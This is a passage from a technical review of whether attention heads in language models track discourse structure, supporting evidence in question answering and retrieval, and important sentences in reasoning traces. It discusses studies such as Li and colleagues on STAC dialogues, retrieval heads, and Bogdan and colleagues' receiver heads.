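DAS = (sum of the weights on the chosen links) / (n − 1)

In the four-unit example, the Eisner tree has a DAS of 0.73/3 = 0.24. A researcher can use the head with the highest average DAS across all dialogues, or choose a head separately for each dialogue.

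A high DAS means a head puts a lot of attention on its own tree, but the tree can still be wrong. A head that always puts half its attention on the previous unit would have a DAS of 0.50 and beat the head in our example, even though its tree doesn't depend on what people say. This seems to happen in practice. In both the dialogue model DialogLED and RoBERTa, the head with the highest average DAS scored 56.8, the same as attach-to-previous.

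DAS did even worse for DialoGPT, the only decoder in the comparison. It picked a head that scored 42.7, while the best head scored 56.2. One possible reason is an attention sink in the first unit, which would give a high DAS to a head that links everything to the opening of the dialogue. Removing the first token and repeating the selection would be an easy way to check this.

The BART results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of human-annotated links that the model predicts. F1 suits STAC better than the dependency score does because some units in STAC have several parents.

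| How the head was chosen | Pretrained | After ordering DailyDialog | After ordering STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one head for all dialogues | 56.6 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| DAS, a head for each dialogue | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| Best on 50 labelled dialogues | 57.4 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| Best on the test dialogues | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.5 |

After ordering training, the best head scores 2.7 points above the attach-to-previous baseline, which ignores the text and scores 56.8. It scores about 14 points below the best supervised parser in the study, which learned from human trees and scores 73.8. Supervised parsers have improved since then. *Improving Dialogue Discourse Parsing through Discourse-aware Utterance Clarification* (2025) lists one at 78.4, and *Llamipa* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned large language model found links substantially better than the previous best parser.

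Part of the gap to the parsers comes from the Eisner algorithm, which can't produce crossing links or give a unit two parents. Of the 109 test dialogues, 61 have at least one of these. On the other 48, the attach-to-previous baseline scores 62.0, and the heads chosen on 50 labelled dialogues beat it by 2.8 points before ordering training on STAC and by 6.1 after. These dialogues are shorter, averaging about 7 units, but about 40% of their links still connect non-adjacent units.

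Fine-tuning on news summaries, dialogue summaries or questions and answers left the best head's score between 57.1 and 57.7, compared with 57.6 for the pretrained model. Only the ordering task clearly raised the score, and the gain was much larger when the training dialogues came from the same game. These comparisons are close to a control for further training, so fine-tuning in general doesn't produce an increase this large. But only the ordering model was trained on STAC, so we can't tell whether it learned from ordering the utterances or from exposure to game chat. The shuffled-label control described earlier would separate these explanations.

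### Links between non-adjacent units

The links between non-adjacent units are the most interesting ones, since attach-to-previous finds none of them by design. William's "no" and Cat's question are an example. Here the results of Li and colleagues are:

| Model | Human links found | Predicted links that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attach-to-previous | 0% | 0% |
| BART, pretrained | 20% | 41% |
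| BART, after ordering STAC | 20% | 44% |

Pretrained BART already finds a fifth of these distant links, and a positional rule can't explain that. This is probably the best evidence in the dialogue study that attention contains discourse structure. Training on the ordering task added almost nothing, since the trained model finds no more distant links and proposes only slightly fewer false ones.

The test dialogues have 1,128 annotated links, so the overall gain of 1.9 points amounts to about 21 more correct links. The share of distant links found stayed at 20%, so most of the 21 must connect neighbouring units, and attach-to-previous already finds all such links. The training seems to have corrected mistakes where BART attached a unit too far back, but it doesn't seem to have taught BART which distant question a reply answers.

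A net gain of 21 links is also not very large compared with the variation expected by chance. If the two models disagreed on 150 links and each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, the net difference would have a standard deviation of about 12.

Training BART on STAC also barely changes the shape of the extracted trees. On the 48 projective dialogues, human trees have an average branching of 1.67, while those from pretrained BART have 1.20 and those from the version trained on STAC have 1.27. This increase of 0.07 is within the variation between training seeds and leaves most of the gap to the human trees. The extracted trees are still too thin and tall, i.e. too similar to a chain.

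Li and colleagues show that their method can work well on some dialogues. In one they chose as an example of a good result, which begins with Cat's question and has 11 units, the model attached 90% of the units correctly. In other dialogues, it predicted a simple chain of adjacent units or proposed incorrect distant links. Almost all their models failed on links that span more than six units, though fewer than 5% of human-annotated links are that long.

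### Solving the task without the structure

An ordering task may not require discourse structure. *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations* (Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues, 2019) tested an older kind of network that computes attention between sentences as a probability distribution over dependency trees. This network wasn't a pretrained Transformer, but it is informative because its design forces it to use trees.

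They trained it on five tasks. In one, it had to tell Wall Street Journal articles from copies with shuffled sentences, and it was right about 95% of the time. But every tree it produced on this task was what the paper calls *vacuous*, meaning that one sentence near the beginning or end of the text is the root and all the others attach directly to it. Such a tree contains no information about how the other sentences relate to each other. When the researchers removed the attention between sentences, accuracy stayed at about 95%.

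The share of vacuous trees varied between tasks:

| Task | Vacuous trees |
|---|---|
| Original or shuffled article | 100% |
| Star rating of a review | 73% |
| Quality of writing | 42% |
| Vote of a speaker in a congressional debate | 38% |
| Quality of writing, with topics matched | 14% |

In the reviews, the root sentence tended to contain words such as "star" and "rating". Reviewers often begin or end with a summary of their opinion, so the network could predict the rating by finding that sentence. Its attention helped with the task but did not follow discourse structure.

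Even where few of the learned trees were vacuous, the rest weren't much better. For the writing-quality task with matched topics, the learned trees had an average height of 4.0, compared with 25.1 for trees from an RST parser. Ferracane and colleagues changed the network to pass information through more levels of the tree, which raised the average height to 9.6 without lowering accuracy. The trees were still very different from the parser's, and the researchers suggest that models may need some training on real discourse trees.

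BART's trees fail differently. Li and colleagues found no vacuous trees among those for the projective dialogues, but many were close to chains. Comparing trees with only one kind of trivial tree would therefore miss the other kind of failure. Pretraining may explain part of the difference, since BART already attended to related units before the ordering task, whereas the older network had to learn everything from labels that it could predict by simpler means.

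### Did training sharpen a structure that was already there?

These studies may show that pretraining gives a model some discourse structure and that training on a suitable task sharpens it. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, the same head was best in the pretrained BART and in both versions trained on ordering. Huber and Carenini found that trees from the same head in different fine-tuned versions of BERT resembled one another more than trees from different heads did. This supports their view that fine-tuning only adjusts existing heads, though the ordering task improved one head more than other tasks did.

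The other reading is that the changes are too small to show that the models learned discourse structure. Both fine-tuning studies found gains of two or three points, on test sets of 38 articles and 109 dialogues. Fine-tuning on some tasks lowers the score. The typical head stays the same, and training on ordering doesn't help the best head find more non-adjacent links, for which a model would most need discourse structure.

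The second reading seems more convincing for fine-tuning. The higher score can fairly be called "sharpening", but the evidence that the model now represents more of the discourse is weak. The summarizers are a clearer case of learning, because their attention started from random weights and came to match human trees better as training continued. So training on a task can make attention follow some discourse structure when pretraining hasn't already done so. How much it can add after pretraining is still unclear.

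A better test would score only the non-adjacent links and compare the ordering model with the shuffled-label control. If the ordering model found, say, 30% of these links and the control found 20%, that would be much stronger evidence than a small rise in the overall score.

### Large language models

More recent work has examined larger models but addressed different questions. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, studied attention in 23 decoders. They trained a probe to identify the relation between two spans that human annotators had already linked, choosing from 17 options such as cause or condition. The texts were in 13 languages.

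For each head, the probe received the maximum attention weight between the two spans and the maximum within each span. Taking the maximum preserves a single strong link between two words, which the mean would dilute, but it also makes the result sensitive to attention sinks. The probe on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters classified 49.1% of the relations correctly. A system fine-tuned for this task reached 47.9%, and probes on larger models beat that system by up to 10.3 points.

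So attention in large models contains a lot of information about how two spans relate, especially in the middle layers. But the probe learned from labelled examples and didn't have to find which spans belong together. Li and colleagues tested a different ability, with an algorithm that used labels only to choose a head. Running a probe on the same models before and after training on a particular task could show whether that training added any of this information.

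*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tested discourse understanding through prompts and did not examine attention. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both now more than a year old, did well on the arithmetic of dates and times but struggled with long-distance dependencies and with naming the relation between two parts of a text. The benchmark contains both sentence-ordering tasks and the STAC dialogues, so researchers could use it to test whether training a model to order sentences also improves its answers about who is replying to whom. For open models, they could then check whether attention changes along with any improvement.

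## Do models attend to the sentences that hold the answer?

In many datasets for question answering and fact-checking, annotators have marked the sentences that support each answer. These labels make the comparison simpler than with discourse trees. If a model has learned to find the evidence, question or answer tokens should attend to the marked sentences.

### Evidence mass and AUC

*Evidence mass* is the total attention on the tokens marked as evidence. *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence token gets more attention than a randomly chosen token from the rest of the text. It is 1 when ranking tokens by attention puts all the evidence first, and 0.5 for a random ranking.

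The two can disagree. Suppose a text has ten tokens, of which two are evidence:

| Pattern | Evidence tokens | Eight other tokens | Evidence mass | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.09 each | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.59, 0.01 | 0.05 each | 0.60 | 0.5 |

In pattern A, both evidence tokens get slightly more attention than every other token. In pattern B, one evidence token gets most of the attention and the other gets less than any non-evidence token. So if we pair each evidence token with each non-evidence token, the evidence token gets more attention in only 8 of the 16 pairs.

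Evidence mass also depends on the length of the evidence, since evenly spread attention would already give 0.20 here. *SelfElicit* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the average attention per evidence token by the average per token over the whole context, which gives 1.4 for pattern A and 3.0 for pattern B. *MuDAF* (2025) includes a stricter measure that ranks whole passages by attention. If a question has two marked passages, a head succeeds only if those are the two it attends to most.

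### Supervised attention on clinical trials

*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) presents 10,137 questions about 2,419 articles. Each question asks whether one treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference, compared with another. Doctors marked the passage that supports each answer.

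Their model was not a pretrained Transformer. It was a recurrent network, which reads the article word by word, with a single attention layer that computes a weighted average over all the words. In some versions, the researchers first trained this layer to attend to the marked passages, and then trained the whole network to answer the questions. The results are averages over five runs:

| Attention | Trained on marked passages first | AUC | Evidence mass | F1 on answers |
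|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the question | No | 0.759 | 0.047 | 0.508 |
| Ignores the question | Yes | 0.880 | 0.129 | 0.505 |
| Depends on the question | No | 0.706 | 0.059 | 0.505 |
| Depends on the question | Yes | 0.836 | 0.125 | 0.520 |

In the first pair of rows, the extra training nearly tripled the evidence mass, but the answers did not improve. So a model's attention can match the evidence much more closely without the model doing any better at the task.

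Finding the evidence can still help. When Lehman and colleagues gave a network only the marked passages, F1 rose to 0.739. With an evidence mass of 0.129, 87% of the weighted average still comes from other words, which may be too much noise for the classifier.

Training on the task also made attention worse at finding the evidence. AUC peaked while the network was learning from the marked passages and fell steeply once it began learning to answer. One probable reason is that the task can be partly done without the article. A network given only the question scored 0.472, presumably because some kinds of treatment tend to produce significant results. A network without attention that was given both the question and the article scored lower, at 0.440. If the question alone is enough for most of the achievable score, the network gains little during training from attending to the evidence.

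The network with the highest AUC in the table, 0.880, distributes its attention the same way whatever the question. Yet 67% of the articles have several questions with different answers, which often depend on different passages. This network probably learned what a sentence reporting a result looks like, for example that it contains a p-value. A high AUC is therefore not enough to show that a model connects a question with its evidence. We also need to know whether its attention changes with the question.

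### Heads that copy from the text

Only a minority of the attention heads in a large language model help find evidence. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these heads using the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to repeat a sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text.

As the model writes each token of its answer, a head scores a hit if its largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it hits. The researchers averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten depths. They called any head that scored at least 0.1 a *retrieval head*. In models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 and Mistral, about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold.

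Disabling the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads lowered it much less. In a more realistic test with questions about news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered Mistral's F1 by up to 23.1%, while disabling random heads had no significant effect. Retrieval heads therefore contribute to the answers, at least when the model has to extract them from the text.

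The set of active heads varies. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 that were active in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain tokens or contexts. According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), the active heads change from one generated token to the next, and other heads cannot replace them. A head that matters only occasionally can be easy to miss when its score is averaged over many texts.

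The copying rule also misses any head that attends to the right sentence when the model then paraphrases it. Most answers are not word-for-word copies of the evidence.

### Ranking passages and subtracting an empty question

A search engine often retrieves a long list of passages and then sorts them again with a slower, more accurate method. In *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) use attention for this second step. They put all the passages into one prompt, followed by the question, and rank the passages by how much attention each receives from the question.

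Raw attention would rank them badly. The researchers found that passages at the start and end of the prompt get extra attention, as do titles, names and punctuation. They remove this bias as follows:

1. Run the model with the real question. For each passage token, average the attention from all the question's tokens, then add up the results over all heads and layers.
2. Replace the question with "N/A" and do the same again. The passages come first, so the model can reuse its computations for them, and this step adds only about 30% to the cost.
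3. Subtract the second score from the first for each token.
4. Drop tokens whose difference is more than two standard deviations below the passage's average.
5. Add up the remaining differences in each passage.

With made-up totals, and leaving out step 4, the effect looks like this:

| Passage | Real question | "N/A" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
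| 3 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Passage 1 gets the most attention, but it gets nearly as much without the question. Attention to Passage 2 increases the most when the question is added, so Passage 2 ranks first by the difference. An attention map that ignored the question, like the one with the highest AUC on clinical trials, would have a difference of zero everywhere.

Summed weights always favour long passages, although Chen and colleagues say that their pooling doesn't. The subtraction removes this advantage too, because the "N/A" run contains the same passages.

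Search researchers measure rankings with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. On two datasets, the method averaged 57.1 out of 100 with Llama 3.1 8B. The average fell to 50.0 without the calibration, and to 46.3 with attention from only the last token of the question. With both changes, it fell to 40.5.

On a wider set of tests, the method slightly outperformed asking the same model to write out a ranking (49.1 against 48.6). Its advantage was much larger on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset (84.5 against 66.7). One FEVER claim is that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*. A keyword search ranks a passage about one of Kieślowski's own films first. The attention method's top result is the passage that names the real director, George A. Romero, so the method isn't only matching words. Shared words can still mislead it, and Chen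 and colleagues blame them for poor results on a dataset about named entities.

The calibration doesn't remove all the bias. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, shuffled the passages and correlated the new scores with those from the original order. The correlation would be 1 if position had no effect on the scores. Across three models and two datasets, it was 0.18 to 0.29 without calibration and 0.30 to 0.49 with it.

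They also found that the calibration can remove the signal itself. Modern prompts often contain instructions, which stay in place when "N/A" replaces the question. If an instruction describes what the user needs, the model already attends to the relevant passages without the question, and the subtraction cancels this. They therefore tried a baseline without the instruction. With Llama 3.1 8B, the nDCG@10 scores (here from 0 to 1) were:

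| Subtracted baseline | InstructIR: a long, different instruction for each question | ExcluIR: one short instruction for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.677 | 0.836 |
| "N/A" with the instruction | 0.228 | 0.845 |
| "N/A" without the instruction | 0.810 | 0.509 |

Neither baseline works for both datasets, so Karypis and colleagues mix them. They subtract λ times the baseline with the instruction and 1 − λ times the baseline without it, and choose λ on a small set of examples. Tests of what a model has learned should also use a carefully chosen baseline, one that keeps whatever is irrelevant to the choice of evidence and leaves out whatever helps to identify it.

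### Heads that respond to the question

Chen and colleagues used every head, including the many that don't help. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, first select the useful ones. For each head h, they compute

score(h) = (1/|q|) × (sum of the attention weights from question tokens to evidence tokens)

Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question, so this is simply the evidence mass, averaged over the question's tokens. They average it over 70 or 128 examples with marked evidence, keep the top 16 heads (32 for a model with 70 billion parameters), and rank new passages by these heads' attention, with the "N/A" calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the choice of heads made a large difference:

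| Heads used | Passage ranking (nDCG@10) | Relevant chat messages found |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8% |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2% |
| 16 copying heads | 43.4 | 81.5% |
| 16 question-focused heads | 47.5 | 85.6% |

In passage ranking, most of the gain over copying heads comes from the new score rather than the more realistic examples. Selecting heads with the new score on the old needle test already gives 46.8. The selection is also fairly stable. When heads were selected using three separate sets of 128 examples, any two of the resulting top-64 lists had 50 to 57 heads in common.

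Only 8 of the top 32 question-focused heads are also among the top 32 copying heads. Disabling the question-focused heads nearly eliminated the model's ability to find needles. Disabling the copying heads did much less harm, even though they were selected using the needle test. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) defines "contextual heads" differently and finds that only 5 of the top 20 are also among the top 20 retrieval heads. So a study that follows "the retrieval heads" through training may reach different conclusions depending on how it defines them.

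Zhang and colleagues subtract the "N/A" run when they rank passages, but not when they choose heads. A head that always attends to the kind of sentence that tends to be evidence could therefore score well. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the subtraction to choose heads, scoring each one by its evidence mass with the real question minus its evidence mass with an uninformative one. This score suits our purposes better because only a head that responds to the question can score well.

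### Tracing an answer to its source

To find out where an answer came from, researchers use attention from the answer rather than from the question, as in passage ranking methods. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) does this with a single head, ranking the context's sentences by the largest attention weight in each.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, combine all the heads in a weighted sum with learned coefficients. For each head, they add up the attention to a source sentence and average it over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, they randomly hide about half of the context and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. A head gets a large coefficient if its attention helps to predict these changes.

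In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini is asked how long a football player's shortest field goal was and answers 21 yards. One attention head attends to his three field goal distances in the article, while others attend to unrelated words. Averaging the heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, whereas the learned combination of heads gives high scores to relevant tokens. Across the datasets, the learned combination performs about as well as methods that hide parts of the text separately for every new answer.

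In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) average attention over all heads in the last third of the layers, without learned coefficients. For documents split into 15 quotes, they hide the two quotes that received the most attention and measure how much less probable the model's own answer becomes, compared with hiding two random quotes. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the effect is 95% as large as when the quotes are chosen by hiding each one in turn. The plain average works much less well for MiniCPM-o 4.5, where learned coefficients raise the effect from 0.105 to 0.432. An unweighted average may therefore make a model seem to ignore evidence that it uses.

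A sentence can support an answer without influencing it. A model may have learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, and so give the same answer when we hide the passage that says so. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure influence. Yan and colleagues also measure it, by hiding text, and they test whether their attention scores pick out the quotes that annotators marked as support. The scores rank the marked quotes above the others with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. Yan and colleagues still treat the hiding test as the main evidence because the two tests can give different results.

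### Do these heads come from task training?

Most of the evidence suggests that retrieval heads form in pretraining. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further on long texts or on chat. The heads' retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its further-trained versions, but below 0.1 between models from different families.

The correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning can exceed 0.8 even if some heads become retrieval heads during fine-tuning. Suppose 40 of 1,000 heads score 0.5 before fine-tuning and the rest score 0. If those 40 keep their scores and ten others rise to 0.5, the correlation is about 0.89, although the number of retrieval heads has grown by a quarter.

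Studies of continued pretraining on long texts found something similar. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), 24 of the top 30 retrieval heads stayed in the top 30 over the first 20 billion tokens, and the overlap between later checkpoints was above 93%. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) counted retrieval heads in models with 600 million parameters. The average number rose from 4.00 to 7.00 with 128 entries per query vector and from 5.00 to 6.33 with 512, and all the earlier heads remained.

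The heads can also appear late in pretraining. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model. The model had about 100 retrieval heads for the first 2 trillion tokens, then the number rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. This is a single training run, so the timing may differ in other models.

Strong attention from a question to the sentences that hold its answer is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning taught the model this link. Fine-tuning may still have made the existing heads more useful. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) treats them as the part of the model that fine-tuning recruits and adapts. To measure this, one could compute each head's evidence mass, minus its value for an uninformative question, before and after fine-tuning. Repeating the comparison with shuffled labels would show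 how much of any increase depends on the task.

In older models, attention was less closely linked to relevance before training on retrieval. *Retrieval as Attention* (2022) encoded questions and documents separately with T5-large and found that attention in only 4 of 24 heads had a non-trivial correlation with relevance, from 0.059 to 0.137. The best head ranked a correct passage in its top ten for 43.5% of questions, compared with 55.5% for a keyword search. Training such a model on retrieval can therefore do much more to create the link between attention and relevance.

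### Right sentence, wrong answer

A model can attend to the right evidence and still fail to use it well. Zhang and colleagues tested models on claims about books, using attention to select five chapters. The selected chapters included 94.6% of the relevant ones for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 98.2% for one with 70 billion. But when the models judged the claims from these chapters, the smaller model's accuracy was 24.4% and the larger model's was 74.1%.

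Models that process images or sound can also focus on the right part of the input and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers attend more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, even when the model's answer is wrong. *TRACE* (2026) measured how much each sound contributed to the answers of five audio models, and found that 66.6% to 72.5% of their wrong answers relied on the correct sound.

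More attention to a statement can even accompany more errors. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) used questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is false. In all ten models, X received a larger share of attention in questions that the model got wrong, even after a correction for the length of X. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them. Perhaps the models answered based on whether X is true, when the task was only to report what the speaker had said.

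A correct answer can be just as misleading. On the clinical-trial task, a model could attend to the marked sentence because it shares words with the question, yet base its answer on the type of treatment. Its evidence mass and accuracy would both be high. Changing the finding in the marked sentence, say from "reduced pain" to "did not reduce pain", would expose the shortcut, because the model's answer would stay the same.

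Low attention to the evidence is also ambiguous when a model writes out its reasoning. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), models had to use evidence spread over a sequence of letters. Writing out their reasoning made them use the letters more evenly, but the final answer still attended mainly to the first and last ones. In the examples the paper traces, part of the answer's attention went to counts the model had written in its reasoning. The evidence had reached the answer through these counts, so an attention matrix that covers only the original text would miss the link.

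## What does sentence-level attention show in reasoning models?

A reasoning model writes most of the text it attends to, and each new sentence of its trace can draw on all the earlier ones. No annotator has marked which sentences matter, so researchers have to measure their importance before comparing it with attention.

Bogdan and colleagues measured both in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this model in early 2025 by fine-tuning a Qwen model on traces from R1, DeepSeek's larger reasoning model. It is old by current standards, but anyone can compare it with its base model, as a study of learning requires.

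Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and chose ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace, 20 in all. The results may not carry over to easier problems, because a single sentence can decide the answer on problems this close to the model's limit, but hardly any sentence could on problems it always solves. The numbers below are from the first version of the paper, published in June 2025 and revised that October.

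They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each sentence with one of eight functions. The four largest groups are:

| Function | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | 32.7% | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Fact retrieval | 20.1% | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
| Plan generation | 15.5% | "Let me compute each term:" |
| Uncertainty management | 14.0% | "Wait, is that always the case?" |

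The other four are setting up the problem, consolidating results, self-checking and stating the final answer.

### Receiver heads and kurtosis

Some heads spread their attention over the whole trace, while others keep returning to a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call the second kind *receiver heads* and find them as follows:

1. Pool each head's token weights into a sentence-attention matrix with the mean rule.
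2. For each sentence, average the attention that it receives from sentences at least four places later. Leaving out closer sentences keeps the ordinary preference for recent text from dominating the score.
3. Compute the kurtosis of these scores within each trace.
4. Average the head's kurtosis over all the traces.

Kurtosis measures how much a set of numbers owes its spread to a few extreme values. For scores x with mean μ, it is

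kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / [mean of (x − μ)²]²

The fourth power makes large deviations count far more than small ones. For ten sentences, some possible results are:

| Attention received by the ten sentences | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Five at 0.01, five at 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Seven at 0.01, three at 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Nine at 0.01, one at 0.10 | 8.1 |
| Nine at 0.010, one at 0.011 | 8.1 |

In the third row, the mean is 0.019, so nine scores deviate by −0.009 and one by 0.081. The large deviation accounts for nearly all of the numerator. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

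The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Kurtosis depends on the shape of the distribution but not its scale, so a head can score highly even if the sentence it attends to most gets only 10% more attention than the rest. Kurtosis also depends on the length of the trace. A single spike gives 8.1 among ten sentences and 98 among 100. Long traces can therefore dominate a head's average, and values from traces of different lengths are hard to compare.

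Position also raises kurtosis. Uniform attention in a decoder favours early sentences, and in a trace of 144 one-token sentences this alone gives a kurtosis of about 5. A head's kurtosis therefore needs to be well above 5 to suggest that the head attends selectively to particular sentences. Attention sinks could also raise kurtosis, since a sink at a line break or colon would make its sentence stand out.

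### Do the same heads stand out each time?

Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the ten problems, and the two sets of scores correlated at r = .67. The split-half formula gives a reliability of about 0.80 for scores on all ten problems, so the differences between heads are stable across problems.

Receiver heads also tend to attend to the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, two heads' attention scores across sentences correlate at r = .60 on average. But the average for randomly chosen heads is r = .45, so most of this correlation isn't specific to receiver heads. All heads share the causal mask, and many may attend more to the same short sentences.

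A stricter comparison would use random heads from the same layers as the receiver heads, because receiver heads are more common in this model's late layers and heads in similar layers may resemble one another anyway. When two heads each have one very large spike, their correlation also depends mostly on whether the spikes fall on the same sentence. An average of .60 could come from every receiver head attending strongly to the same one or two sentences per trace, with little correlation across the rest.

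### Which sentences receive the attention?

Sentences that plan, manage uncertainty or self-check receive the most attention through the top 16 heads, and sentences that carry out active computation receive very little. Bogdan and colleagues found the same ordering in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that DeepSeek made in the same way from Meta's Llama. In that model, each of the first three types received significantly more attention than fact retrieval and active computation.

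They used the top 64 heads for the Llama model because the differences were clearer than with 16. They used 32 elsewhere in the paper. Each of these choices is reasonable, but picking the number of heads after seeing the results makes the differences look somewhat larger than they are.

Sentence length is a more serious concern. As discussed under pooling, the mean rule can give long sentences too little weight, and calculations tend to be long because Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. A head that puts the same attention on the last token of every sentence would therefore seem to attend more to short remarks such as "Hmm, let's see." than to calculations. Repeating the analysis with the share rule would show how much of the difference in attention remains.

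Position could also distort the comparison between types. A sentence late in the trace competes for attention with more preceding sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. They report that exploratory analyses gave no sign that position invalidates their findings, but their only correction was to leave out pairs of nearby sentences. Subtracting an average position profile, as described earlier, would be a simple improvement.

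Position is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Self-checking sentences receive a lot of attention even though they mostly come in the second half of a trace, where competition for attention is greatest. Position could account for this only if being close to later sentences outweighed that competition.

### Replacing a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues used *resampling* to find out which sentences matter without looking at attention. They stopped the trace just before a sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times, each time writing a new sentence and then a new solution. They compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence.

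An earlier method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This makes calculations look most important, because the answer changes as results come in. But if an earlier sentence has already proposed the calculation, the model will carry it out however it words the next sentence. Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning before it answers, so it can show the importance of the sentence that proposed the calculation.

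A replacement often means the same as the original. Bogdan and colleagues therefore turned both sentences into vectors with a small embedding model and kept only replacements whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median. A sentence's *counterfactual importance* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of final answers. Suppose that the model answers "19 bits" 70% of the time and "20 bits" 30% of the time after the original sentence, but 20% and 80% after different ones. The divergence is

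0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53

It would be 0 if the answers were equally common in both sets. By this measure, planning and uncertainty management sentences matter more than fact retrieval and active computation sentences in both the Qwen and Llama models. The estimates are noisy for some sentences because the filter can leave fewer than ten different replacements. This is more of a problem for calculations, because the model usually writes much the same thing again.

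Resampling can also measure a sentence's effect on a later sentence. The effect is the probability that the later sentence, or one with the same meaning, appears when the model keeps the earlier sentence, minus the probability that it appears when the model writes something different in the earlier sentence's place. In a problem about printed page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Effects can also be negative, as when one calculation lowered by 0.16 the probability that the model would later go through its steps again.

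Bogdan and colleagues averaged the absolute size of these effects over distant later sentences and compared the result with the attention from the top 64 receiver heads. The rank correlation averaged .22 (95% confidence interval .17 to .30) and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. If the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution, a sentence with above-median attention would have an above-median effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

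Noise in the resampling lowers this correlation, so the true relation may be stronger. But position could raise it, since a late sentence may have both more influence and more attention because its successors are near. The correlation is consistent across traces, so one unusual problem can't explain it, but position still could because it affects every trace.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

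Bogdan and colleagues also suppressed all attention to a sentence, in every head and layer, and ran the model over the rest of the original trace. For each later token, they computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the suppression. They then averaged the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence's tokens to get one number for each pair of sentences.

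The method aims to isolate direct effects by keeping the later text fixed. Resampling measures the total effect, including anything that passes through the sentences in between, so the two methods shouldn't agree perfectly. Their matrices had a mean rank correlation of .20, rising to .34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart, where there is less room for indirect effects. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces.

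Attention from receiver heads had a correlation of .19 with the average effect of suppression, about as weak as its correlation with the effect of resampling. This is surprisingly low given that suppression works by removing attention, but it does so in all 1,920 heads, and the receiver heads are a small minority chosen for the shape of their attention. Suppression also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, so some of the measured effects may come from disruption rather than lost information.

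### The three measures on one problem

One of the ten problems is to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in base 2. The model starts with the shortcut that each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits should give 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, and the leading zero that would pad it to four bits doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

At sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. This leads to 419,430, which needs 19 bits, and then to a long attempt to reconcile the two answers. The sentences that each method picks out overlap only in part:

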